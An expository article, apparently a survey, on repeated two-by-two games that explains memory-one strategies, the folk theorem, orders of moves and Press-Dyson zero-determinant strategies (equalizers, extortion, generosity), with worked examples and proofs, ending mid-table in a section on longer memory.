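# Memory, Commitment and the Order of Moves in Repeated Two-by-Two Games

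## The games, the strategies and three meanings of going first

A two-by-two game has two players with two possible actions each, and so four possible outcomes. Every outcome gives each player a payoff, a number for how much that player values it. When the same two players play the same game repeatedly, each can base the next action on what happened earlier, and this changes which outcomes are stable. Economists use these repeated games to study how firms keep prices high without a contract, and biologists use them to study why animals share food. How the players fare depends on the payoffs, how far back they look, and who settles on a course of action first.

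Below, the players are X (she) and Y (he), and the single game that they repeat is the stage game.

### Five stage games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times. The story about two prisoners and a prosecutor came from Albert Tucker, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), wanted to explain the game to psychologists.

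A player earns R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Authors often add the condition 2R > T + S, under which two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than two who always cooperate. The most common values in the literature are T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0, as Press and Dyson (2012) note in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. With these values, X earns more by defecting whatever Y does, getting 5 instead of 3 if Y cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Y defects. The same is true for Y. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Each player then earns 1, although each would earn 3 if both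 cooperated.

The table sets this game beside four others. Each cell gives X's payoff, then Y's.

| Game (first action / second action) | Both first | X first, Y second | X second, Y first | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Snowdrift (cooperate / defect) | 3, 3 | 2.5, 5 | 5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt (stag / hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
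| Battle of the sexes (X's favourite / Y's favourite) | 5, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 5 |
| Matching pennies (heads / tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the snowdrift game, also known as chicken, a snowdrift blocks two drivers, and either can cooperate by shovelling. The payoffs here come from *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Pracher and Pal, 2026). They differ from those of the prisoner's dilemma only in S, which exceeds P because a driver who shovels alone at least gets home. Each driver does best by cooperating if the other defects and defecting if the other cooperates, so a single round has two equilibria in fixed actions, and each driver prefers the one in which the other shovels. (In a third equilibrium, both cooperate with probability 3/7.) Raising S to 2.5 also breaks the condition 2R > T + S, so two drivers who take turns shovelling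 average 3.75 each, more than the 3 they would get from always shovelling together.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only if both try. Neither wants to desert a partner who is certain to hunt stag, so both hunting stag is an equilibrium. But a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets nothing, while hunting hare guarantees a payoff of at least 2. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and with these payoffs it is the safer (risk-dominant) one.

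The battle of the sexes concerns a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. The payoffs follow Roemheld's *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013). Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, and each partner prefers a different one. If they instead randomise, each choosing their own favourite with probability 2/3, they often miss each other and both average 7/3, less than the 3 that the disappointed partner gets when they meet. In matching pennies, X wins if the two coins match and Y wins if they differ. No pair of fixed actions is stable, and in the only equilibrium both players choose heads or tails with equal probability and average zero.

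Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, sets R = 1 and P = 0 in all three symmetric games, so they differ only in the payoffs S = u and T = 1 + v. The standard prisoner's dilemma has u = −0.5 and v = 1, the snowdrift game has u = 0.75 and v = 1, and the stag hunt has u = −1 and v = −0.5. Taking turns gives a higher average payoff than constant cooperation exactly when u + v exceeds 1.

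### Repetition and the discount factor

Rational players do not cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect. That removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Theorists therefore mostly study games without a known last round.

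Such a game needs a rule for adding up payoffs over an endless future. The usual rule multiplies each round's payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, once for every round of delay. A player who earns π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on then has the repeated-game payoff

(1 − δ)(π₁ + δπ₂ + δ²π₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts the total back on the scale of the stage game, so a player who earns 3 in every round has a payoff of 3. δ can represent either patience or the chance of another round. John Nash pointed out that the two are equivalent in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. If δ is the chance of another round, a game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average. As δ approaches 1, the payoff approaches the long-run average per round, which many of the proofs use directly.

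### Strategies as lists of probabilities

A strategy for the repeated game assigns a probability of cooperating to every possible history. Most strategies are too unwieldy to study, so theorists restrict how much of the history a player uses. A memory-n strategy uses only the outcomes of the last n rounds, and a reactive-n strategy uses only the other player's actions in those rounds.

A memory-one strategy consists of the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action written first, plus the probability of cooperating on the opening move. Five such strategies recur often.

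| Strategy | Opening | After CC, CD, DC, DD | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D | (0, 0, 0, 0) | defect whatever happens |
| Tit-for-tat | C | (1, 0, 1, 0) | copy the other player's last action |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | (1, x, 1, x), with x between 0 and 1 | as tit-for-tat, but forgive a defection with probability x |
| Grim trigger | C | (1, 0, 0, 0) | cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever |
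| Win-stay lose-shift | C | (1, 0, 0, 1) | repeat the last action after earning 5 or 3, switch after 1 or 0 |

The first three strategies are reactive because their first and third entries are equal, as are their second and fourth. Grim trigger is not reactive, because in this memory-one version a player's own accidental defection sets off the punishment just as the other player's would.

### From two strategies to two payoffs

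Suppose X plays p = (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) and Y plays q = (q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄). The last outcome fixes both players' probabilities for the next round, so play moves among four states, and nothing before the last round matters. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain. Its transition probabilities are products:

| Last round (X, Y) | to CC | to CD | to DC | to DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ | p₁(1−q₁) | (1−p₁)q₁ | (1−p₁)(1−q₁) |
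| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂(1−q₃) | (1−p₂)q₃ | (1−p₂)(1−q₃) |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃(1−q₂) | (1−p₃)q₂ | (1−p₃)(1−q₂) |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄(1−q₄) | (1−p₄)q₄ | (1−p₄)(1−q₄) |

The indices cross in the middle rows because what X sees as CD, Y sees as DC. Over many rounds the chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state. These shares, written v, stay the same after another step of the chain. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, X's payoff is 3v(CC) + 0v(CD) + 5v(DC) + 1v(DD), and Y's is the same with the 0 and the 5 swapped.

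When X plays generous tit-for-tat with x = 1/3 and Y chooses each move by tossing a coin, the chain spends a third of its time in CC, a third in CD, a sixth in DC and a sixth in DD. X averages 2 and Y about 2.83. Y would have averaged 2.33 by always defecting and 3 by always cooperating.

The long-run share of rounds spent in each state can depend on how play began only if some of the probabilities are 0 or 1. Two tit-for-tat players who both open with C cooperate forever and earn 3 per round. If one opens with D, they swap roles every round and average 2.5, and if both do, they defect forever and earn 1. Press and Dyson therefore call the score of tit-for-tat against itself indeterminate. Any small chance of error removes the dependence on the opening moves. The chain then spends a quarter of its time in each state, and both players average 2.25 however rare the errors are. Under rare errors,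 two grim-trigger players average nearly 1, while two win-stay lose-shift players stay near 3 because a slip leads to one round of mutual defection and then both switch back to cooperation.

With discounting, the first round always counts toward the average payoff. If v₀ lists the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, M is the matrix above and I is the identity matrix, the weights on the four payoffs are (1 − δ)v₀(I − δM)⁻¹.

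### How strategies multiply

Each extra round of memory multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so a memory-three strategy needs 64 entries, one for each history. In *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024) write one of these entries as p with the index CCCDDC. It is the probability that a player cooperates when both players cooperated three rounds ago, only the co-player defected two rounds ago, and only the player defected in the last round.

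| Rounds remembered | Probabilities, memory-n | Probabilities, reactive-n | Memory-n strategies without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

These counts exclude opening moves. Including them raises the number of memory-one strategies from 16 to 32, and the number of memory-two strategies from 65,536 to about 2.1 million. The memory-two count grows more because those players also need a rule for the second round, when there is only one round to remember. Computing payoffs also takes more work, since a game between two memory-two players requires solving a chain with 16 states.

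*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) is limited to reactive strategies because there are fewer of them, as the reactive column shows, and because they are easier to read. Tit-for-two-tats, for instance, is (1, 1, 1, 0) over the other player's last two actions, which means that it defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row.

### The folk theorem and the surplus of equilibria

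Grim trigger shows how repetition makes cooperation stable. If both players use it in the standard prisoner's dilemma, each earns 3 per round. A player who defects gets 5 once and at most 1 per round from then on, so defecting is worth at most 5(1 − δ) + δ. This is no more than 3 when δ is at least 1/2. Osborne (2018) does the same calculation with a temptation payoff of 4 in the lecture slides *ECO2030* and gets a threshold of 1/3.

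The same threat can protect almost any pattern of play, not just constant cooperation. This result is called the folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them when they reply as well as possible. In the standard prisoner's dilemma it is 1, since either player can defect every time. By the folk theorem, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than their minimax payoff is the result of some Nash equilibrium, provided δ is close enough to 1. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves this classical version in one paragraph. The players follow the pattern that yields the desired averages, and if one of them departs from it, the other holds that player to the minimax payoff forever.

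In the prisoner's dilemma, the punisher has no reason to back down from the threat, because the punishment is mutual defection, which is already an equilibrium of the stage game. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in two-player games generally, suitably designed punishments of limited length make the threats credible.

A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by mixing the four outcomes over time. For the standard prisoner's dilemma, the feasible pairs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). In the sketch, dots and hashes mark the feasible pairs, with hashes for those that give both players at least 1.

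```
Y's payoff
 5 | .
   |    .
 4 |    .  #  #
   |    .  #  #  #
 3 |    .  #  #  #  #  #
   |       #  #  #  #  #
 2 |       #  #  #  #  #  #
   |       #  #  #  #  #  #  #
 1 |       #  #  #  #  #  #  #
   |                   .  .  .  .
 0 |                               .
   +---------------------------------
     0     1     2     3     4     5   X's payoff
```

The hashed part has corners at (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 13/3), and covers two thirds of the whole figure. Some of the payoff pairs in it are very unfair. For example, Y might cooperate in every round while X cooperates only in every other round, with permanent mutual defection as the penalty for any deviation. X then averages close to 4 and Y close to 1.5, but Y cannot gain by deviating once δ reaches about 0.85.

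So the theory permits full cooperation, permanent defection and nearly everything between. Roemheld points out that the theorem shows players can sustain these payoffs but does not predict whether they will reach them. This is the problem of equilibrium selection, and it varies from game to game. The stag hunt and the battle of the sexes have more than one equilibrium even in a single round. In matching pennies, repetition adds no new equilibrium payoffs, because the two players' payoffs always sum to zero and each player can secure an average of zero.

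### Who goes first

An obvious way to narrow the choice is to let one player go first. The literature uses that phrase for three different arrangements.

The first meaning is commitment. X fixes a strategy for the whole repeated game and cannot change it. Y observes that strategy and then chooses his own. The players can still move simultaneously in each round. Press and Dyson, whose zero-determinant strategies force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, picture X as having set her strategy and gone to lunch. If she has committed to generous tit-for-tat with x = 1/3, Y's long-run average payoff is at most 3, which he gets by always cooperating. If she has committed to always-defect, his best reply is to defect. "Reaction order" here means the order in which the players fix their strategies.

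Going first can also mean moving first within each round. In the model of LaPorte and colleagues, the leader acts first in every round, and the follower sees that action before acting. A player whose face gives away the coming move becomes a leader involuntarily. A follower who ignores all earlier rounds has four strategies without randomising: always cooperate, always defect, copy the leader or do the opposite. Copying resembles tit-for-tat without the delay. A player who defects against tit-for-tat gets a payoff of 5 before it responds, whereas a leader facing a copier can only reach CC or DD. In matching pennies, the follower wins every round.

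Finally, in an alternating game the players take turns, so there is no common round. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) gives the example of vampire bats that donate blood to one another. Suppose X moves on odd turns and Y on even ones. At turn 5, X remembers her own action at turn 3 and Y's at turn 4. At turn 6, Y remembers his own action at turn 4 and X's at turn 5. Both players have memory one, but they react to different pairs of actions.

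Alternating play and leader-follower play can have the same sequence of moves, X, Y, X, Y, but their payoffs are assigned differently. A leader and a follower receive payoffs from each pair of actions, whereas Park and colleagues assign payoffs to every single action: cooperating costs the actor c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. This is the donation game, with R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. It requires T + S = R + P, which the standard values do not satisfy, since 5 + 0 is not 3 + 1. *Autocratic strategies for alternating games* (2016) distinguishes strict alternation from random alternation, in which one player may act several times before the other gets a turn.

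A player can be first in one sense and second in another. Suppose Y moves first in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, and X has committed beforehand to copying Y's move. X then leads in commitment but follows within each round. Y cooperates because he gets 3 in a round if he cooperates and 1 if he defects.

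## Proofs of what one player can enforce alone

Suppose X fixes a memory-one strategy p = (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) and Y may answer it with anything he likes. Their long-run average payoffs, s_X and s_Y, depend on both strategies, so one might expect that X alone determines neither. Press and Dyson showed that she can nevertheless choose p so that

αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0

whatever Y does, where α, β and γ are numbers that she picks in advance. On a graph of the two payoffs this equation is a straight line. Y decides where on the line the players end up, but he cannot leave it.

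### A payoff as a determinant

The proof starts from the Markov matrix M and the long-run shares v of the four outcomes. The shares satisfy vM = v, so v(M − I) = 0. X's average payoff is v · S_X, where S_X = (R, S, T, P), and Y's is v · S_Y, where S_Y = (R, T, S, P).

A determinant is a number computed from a square matrix, and it is zero whenever two columns are equal. The determinant of M − I is zero because v(M − I) = 0. Every square matrix also has an adjugate, and the product of the two is the determinant times I. For M − I that product is zero, so multiplying any row of the adjugate by M − I gives zero, just as it does for v. When the chain has only one stationary v, each row is therefore a multiple of v.

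The bottom row of the adjugate consists, up to sign, of four 3 × 3 determinants, each formed from the first three columns of M − I with one row omitted. The entries of this row are also the coefficients in the expansion, along the last column, of any 4 × 4 determinant with the same first three columns. So if any four numbers f = (f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄) replace the last column of M − I, the determinant of the new matrix is proportional to v · f.

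Adding one column to another does not change a determinant, and Press and Dyson add the first column to the second and the third. In the CC row, the first two entries are p₁q₁ − 1 and p₁(1 − q₁), which sum to p₁ − 1. Y's probability q₁ drops out because the columns for CC and CD together cover every case in which X cooperates next. The other rows simplify in the same way:

| Last round | Mixed column | X's column | Y's column | Free column |
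|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

Call the determinant of this matrix D(f), and write **1** for (1, 1, 1, 1). Because the four shares sum to 1, s_X = D(S_X)/D(**1**) and s_Y = D(S_Y)/D(**1**). A determinant is also linear in each column, which gives

αs_X + βs_Y + γ = D(αS_X + βS_Y + γ**1**) / D(**1**).

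X now picks her probabilities so that her column equals the free one:

(p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄) = αS_X + βS_Y + γ**1**.

When two columns are equal, the determinant in the numerator is zero whatever Y puts in his own column, which is why the strategy is called zero-determinant. The probabilities p₁ to p₄ must also all lie between 0 and 1, and X cannot enforce the many lines that fail this condition.

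### The same result by adding up changes

The determinant proves the result but gives little idea of why it is true. X's column, however, has a simple meaning. It is p minus the vector (1, 1, 0, 0), which represents the strategy of always repeating one's own last action. Each entry is therefore the change in X's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. After CC, for instance, this probability goes from 1 to p₁, a change of p₁ − 1.

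When these changes are added up over the rounds, all but the first and last terms cancel, leaving X's probability of cooperating at the end minus her probability at the start. This difference lies between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts. If her column equals αS_X + βS_Y + γ**1**, the expected departures from the line also add up to a number between −1 and 1, so their average per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, describe conditions of this kind as next-round corrections, because X's next action makes up for the previous round's departure from the line.

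Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, uses the cancellation to cover games in which the average frequencies of the four outcomes never settle down. Earlier proofs for games without discounting assumed that they do. In Ueda's example, X plays tit-for-tat while Y alternates between blocks of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the one before. Y's share of cooperative moves keeps swinging between about 1/4 and 3/4. With the standard payoffs, both players' average payoffs keep swinging between about 1.5 and 2.5, but the expected gap between their total payoffs never exceeds 5, the gap produced by a single round in which one player defects and the other cooperates.

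The argument assumes nothing about Y's strategy, so it holds however much he remembers. It also covers two tit-for-tat players, for whom the determinant formula fails because D(**1**) is zero. But it concerns long-run averages, and with a discount factor below 1, X can enforce fewer lines.

### Fixing Y's payoff

If X sets α = 0, her own payoff drops out of the equation and only Y's is left. Suppose she wants Y to average r. Her strategy must then have the form

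p = (1 − b(R − r), 1 − b(T − r), b(r − S), b(r − P))

for some number b. A negative b cannot work, since it would require r to be at least T and at most S. With b positive, p₁ is at most 1 only if r ≤ R, and p₄ is at least 0 only if r ≥ P. X can meet all the other conditions by making b small enough. She can therefore hold Y to any average from P to R, and to no other. Strategies that do this are equalizers.

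Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains these limits without algebra. With the standard payoffs, Y can guarantee himself at least 1 by always defecting, so X cannot hold his score below 1. If Y always cooperates, he gets at most 3, so X cannot hold his score above 3.

For r = 2 and b = 1/4 the formula gives p = (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Two simple opponents show it at work.

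If Y always cooperates, play moves between CC and DC. Let c be the share of rounds in which X cooperates. She cooperates with probability 3/4 after CC and 1/2 after DC, so c = (3/4)c + (1/2)(1 − c), which gives c = 2/3. Y earns 3 in two thirds of the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 2.

If Y always defects, X cooperates with probability 1/4 after either outcome. Y earns 5 in a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the others, so Y's average payoff is again 5/4 + 3/4 = 2.

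X fixes Y's payoff at 2, but her own depends entirely on how he plays. She averages 11/3, or about 3.67, against the cooperator and 0.75 against the defector, which are the highest and lowest payoffs she can get while Y gets 2.

By Ueda's bound, Y's expected payoffs depart from r by a total of at most 1/b. This is 4 for the strategy above, so after 400 rounds Y's expected average is within 0.01 of 2. Luck in a single game has a larger effect. Roemheld simulated an equalizer with a target of 2.5 in a version of chicken, against a Y who chose at random. Y's average payoff was 2.43 after 7,000 rounds of one game, while the average over 10,000 such games was 2.50.

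Press and Dyson knew of no earlier description of zero-determinant strategies, but Roemheld points out that Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had studied equalizers in 1997, under another name and with a different proof. Press and Dyson suggest that X could switch slowly from one equalizer to another, for example to make Y's payoff depend on some arbitrary property of his last thousand moves.

X cannot fix her own score. With β = 0, the only p that meets the conditions in any prisoner's dilemma is (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats her opening move forever and does not fix her score. With the standard payoffs, she gets at most 1 if Y always defects and at least 3 if he always cooperates, so no strategy can give her the same score in both cases.

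### Extortion

Since X cannot fix her own payoff, the next best thing for her is to tie it to Y's on favourable terms. An extortionate strategy enforces

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

with an extortion factor χ above 1. For every unit that Y gains over the mutual-defection payoff, X gains χ units. Press and Dyson set X's column equal to φ[(S_X − P**1**) − χ(S_Y − P**1**)], where φ is a small positive number. With the standard payoffs this gives

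p = (1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0),

which is a genuine strategy for any χ ≥ 1 as long as φ is no more than 1/(4χ + 1). The value of φ has no effect on the line. It governs how strongly X reacts to the last round, and so how quickly the averages approach the line.

The last entry is always 0. Mutual defection gives both players P, so it is already on the line and needs no correction. An extortioner therefore never resumes cooperation after both have defected, and Y has to cooperate first.

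For χ = 3, φ can be at most 1/13. Choosing half of that, φ = 1/26, gives p = (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. Y then averages 21/11, about 1.91, and X averages 41/11, about 3.73, so X's gain over 1 is three times Y's, as χ = 3 requires. If Y always defects, X eventually defects too and never cooperates again, so from then on each gets 1 per round.

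Y does best by always cooperating, because his payoff rises along the line and full cooperation takes him to its upper end. In general the two payoffs there are

s_X = (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and s_Y = (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ).

| χ | X's best payoff | Y's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |

Increasing χ from 3 to 10 gives X only 0.4 more and takes away about two thirds of what Y gains by cooperating. As χ grows without limit, X's best payoff approaches 13/3 and Y's approaches 1, and a payoff of 1 would give Y no reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson note that this limits how greedy X can usefully be.

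At χ = 1 the two payoffs are equal. If X also sets φ to its maximum of 1/5, the formula becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit-for-tat. Theorists had known for decades that tit-for-tat players end up with the same payoff as their opponents, but Press and Dyson observe that someone who knew only this case could easily conclude, wrongly, that any such link between the payoffs has to be fair.

An extortioner does not necessarily do well against everyone. When both players enforce a line, their payoffs fall where the lines cross. The lines of an extortioner and a tit-for-tat player cross at (1, 1), and so do those of two extortioners. Shulman wrote his account partly out of annoyance with popular claims that extortion had displaced tit-for-tat, and this result is one of his reasons for rejecting them. The theorem guarantees X a favourable ratio of gains, but the size of those gains depends on Y.

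### Generosity

X can also anchor her line at the other end, at mutual cooperation:

R − s_X = χ(R − s_Y).

X's average payoff now falls short of R by χ times as much as Y's. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call these strategies generous. They use the inverse ratio, so their χ is below 1 where Press and Dyson's is above 1. Either both players get R or the generous player gets less than the other.

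With the standard payoffs, Shulman gives the example

p = (1, (χ − 1)/(3χ + 2), 1, 2(χ − 1)/(3χ + 2)).

For χ = 3 this is (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11). The first entry is now the fixed one, because mutual cooperation already lies on the line. X cooperates with probability 2/11 after being exploited and 4/11 after mutual defection. At χ = 1 the strategy is again tit-for-tat.

Here is how four strategies fare against three simple opponents. Each cell gives X's average payoff, then Y's.

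| X's strategy | Y always cooperates | Y tosses a coin | Y always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalizer, r = 2 | 3.67, 2.00 | 2.36, 2.00 | 0.75, 2.00 |
| Extortionate, χ = 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.56, 1.52 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.25, 2.25 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Generous, χ = 3 | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.06, 2.69 | 0.69, 2.23 |

Always cooperating earns Y the most against each of the last three strategies. The extortioner and the generous player both give Y an incentive to cooperate, but they differ in who loses more when he defects. A defector lowers the generous player's payoff by 2.31 relative to full cooperation and his own by only 0.77.

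All of these strategies belong to one family, which Dimou and McAvoy write as κ − s_X = χ(κ − s_Y), with χ at least 1. The line passes through the point where both players get κ, and κ can be anything from P to R. Extortion is the case κ = P and generosity the case κ = R. As χ grows, the line tilts towards the horizontal, and in the limit it fixes Y's payoff at κ, so the family also includes equalizers. The parameter range that Stewart and Plotkin give also includes lines that slope downwards, on which Y can gain only if X loses.

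### Strategies that enforce no line

Most memory-one strategies do not belong to this family. X has four probabilities to choose, and the requirement that her column be a combination of S_X, S_Y and **1** takes away one degree of freedom. With the standard payoffs, that requirement is

3p₁ + p₄ = 2(p₂ + p₃) + 1.

Among the familiar strategies, tit-for-tat passes this test, while always-defect, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat fail it. Generous tit-for-tat is therefore not generous in Stewart and Plotkin's sense at these payoffs, despite its name. If X forgives with probability 1/3, the payoffs are (3, 3) against a cooperator, (2, 2.83) against a coin-tosser and (0.67, 2.33) against a defector, and these three points do not lie on a line.

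Whether a strategy confines the two players' scores to a line depends on the game's payoffs. Dimou and McAvoy took weighted averages of always-defect and tit-for-tat and matched each with 10,000 random opponents. In a game with R, S, T, P = 1, −1, 2, 0, where R + P = T + S, the scores fell on a line for every weighted average. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5, 1, they generally spread over a two-dimensional region.

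X can also enforce a line by ignoring the past. If X cooperates with the same probability in every round, the pair of payoffs depends only on how often Y cooperates, and it moves along a straight segment as Y varies this. By always defecting, for example, X confines the payoffs to the segment from (1, 1) to (5, 0). *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) proves that, among memory-one strategies in such games, only these unconditional strategies and the zero-determinant ones enforce a linear relation. The two classes are distinct unless R + P = T + S.

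### The other two-by-two games

The determinant formula does not depend on the payoffs, and Press and Dyson say that zero-determinant strategies exist algebraically in every repeated two-by-two game, but the probabilities may not lie between 0 and 1. *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Ueda, 2022) gives a simple test for whether they do. Provided that αs_X + βs_Y + γ is not zero for all four outcomes, X can enforce αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0 with a zero-determinant strategy if and only if one of her actions keeps the left-hand side at or below zero in a single round, whatever Y does, and her other action keeps it at or above zero.

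For equalizers the test comes down to comparing what Y can earn after each of X's actions.

| Game | Y's payoff if X takes her first action | Y's payoff if X takes her second action | Values at which X can fix Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Snowdrift | 3 or 5 | 2.5 or 1 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Stag hunt | 4 or 3 | 0 or 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Battle of the sexes | 3 or 1 | 1 or 5 | none |
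| Matching pennies | −1 or 1 | 1 or −1 | none |

In the first three games there is a gap between the two columns, and X can choose any value in it. This agrees with the general range that Roemheld derives for symmetric games of this type, from the larger of S and P to the smaller of R and T. In the stag hunt X cannot guarantee Y the 4 for hunting stag together, because Y can always hunt hare, and then he gets no more than 3. In the snowdrift game X's range is narrow because Y can secure 2.5 by shovelling every time.

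The same comparison for X's own payoffs leaves no gap in any of the five games. Roemheld notes that X could fix her own payoff in this way only if every outcome of one action were better for her than every outcome of the other, in which case she would have little reason to do so.

"None" in the last two rows applies only to zero-determinant strategies. Dimou and McAvoy show that a player who chooses her actions with constant probabilities can fix a payoff without meeting the usual condition. In the battle of the sexes, X can fix Y's average payoff at 7/3 by going to her own favourite place with probability 2/3 every evening, since he then averages 7/3 at either place. If she goes there with probability 1/3 instead, her own average payoff is fixed at 7/3. In matching pennies, she can play heads or tails with equal probability, and both players then average zero. She cannot adjust any of these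 values.

Extortion carries over to the other games only in part. In the snowdrift game, an X who anchors her line at the mutual-defection payoff of 1 can choose χ no higher than 8/3, and at that limit she achieves no more than she could by always defecting. If she anchors it anywhere from 2.5 to 3, Roemheld's conditions allow any χ, but the line then extends below the anchor, where she gets less than Y. With an anchor of 2.5 and χ = 3, one possible strategy is (13/15, 0, 1/3, 2/5). If Y always cooperates, he gets 2.86 and X gets 3.57. If he always defects, he gets 2.14 and she gets 1.43. Defecting therefore lowers his payoff by 0.71 and hers by three times as much.

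Roemheld calls this extorting the extortioner. It can happen even in a prisoner's dilemma if T + S < 2P, which means that two players who alternate between CD and DC do worse than two who always defect. The standard payoffs do not meet this condition, but R, S, T, P = 10, 0, 11, 9 do. With these payoffs, a Y who chooses each move by coin toss against an extortioner with χ = 10 averages about 8.75, while the extortioner averages about 6.46.

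In the stag hunt, X can enforce extortion from an anchor of 2 with any χ, but she gains nothing by it. With χ = 3, if Y always hunts stag, Y gets 2.55 and X gets 3.64, whereas both would get 4 if X always hunted stag too. No outcome of the stage game gives X more than mutual cooperation, so she can only get ahead of Y by making both worse off. Generosity has a limit here as well, since a line through (4, 4) requires χ to be 4 or less.

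Tit-for-tat enforces equal payoffs in all three symmetric games. In the battle of the sexes, X can also enforce them with the rule (0, 1, 0, 1), where the first action means going to her favourite place. If the couple met last time, she goes to the other place next, and if they missed each other, she returns to the same place. If her partner always goes where she goes, both average 4. If he always goes to his own favourite, they will before long be at different places, and both then get 1 from that point on because she stays put. Roemheld finds that unequal lines exist in this game only when missing each other is equally bad for both partners at either place. That is true of the payoffs used here, so X can choose any χ from 1/2 to 2, measured from a payoff of 1. She can also enforce the χ = 2 line by always going to her own favourite place, which is a much simpler rule.

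## Proofs of what longer memory adds to enforcement

The strategies that enforce payoff relations in the proofs above depend on at most the previous round, and Y cannot escape those relations by remembering more. Longer memory could still give Y an advantage over memory-one strategies that enforce no line, or let X enforce relations that she cannot enforce with a short memory. Press and Dyson remark that a bridge player who remembers every card has an advantage over one who remembers only the last trick, but they prove that Y has no such advantage when he plays the same game indefinitely against an X who never changes her strategy.

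### Replacing a long memory with a short one

Suppose X remembers one round and Y remembers many. According to the theorem, Y could switch to some memory-one strategy without changing either player's average payoff.

For the proof, let H₀ be the history that both players remember and H₁ the older history that only Y remembers. P(x, y) is the share of rounds in which X plays x and Y plays y. The average payoffs depend only on these shares, and each share is an average over histories:

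P(x, y) = Σ P(x, y | H₀, H₁) P(H₀, H₁).

The players move simultaneously, so their choices are independent given the history. X's choice also cannot depend on H₁, because she has forgotten it:

P(x, y) = Σ P(x | H₀) P(y | H₀, H₁) P(H₀, H₁).

X's factor is the same for every H₁, so it can move outside the sum over H₁, which leaves an inner sum over H₁ and an outer sum over H₀:

P(x, y) = Σ P(x | H₀) [Σ P(y | H₀, H₁) P(H₁ | H₀)] P(H₀).

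The bracket is Y's average probability of playing y after H₀, whatever happened earlier. Call it P(y | H₀). Then

P(x, y) = Σ P(x | H₀) P(y | H₀) P(H₀).

H₀ is the last outcome, so the shares on the left equal the shares P(H₀) on the right. These shares stay the same from round to round when Y plays the memory-one strategy P(y | H₀), so they are also long-run shares of the new Markov chain.

As a small example, let Y play tit-for-two-tats, defecting only after two defections in a row, against the equalizer (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which holds his average at 2. Solving the chain gives these shares:

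| Last round (X, Y) | X's action in the round before | Share of rounds | Y's next action |
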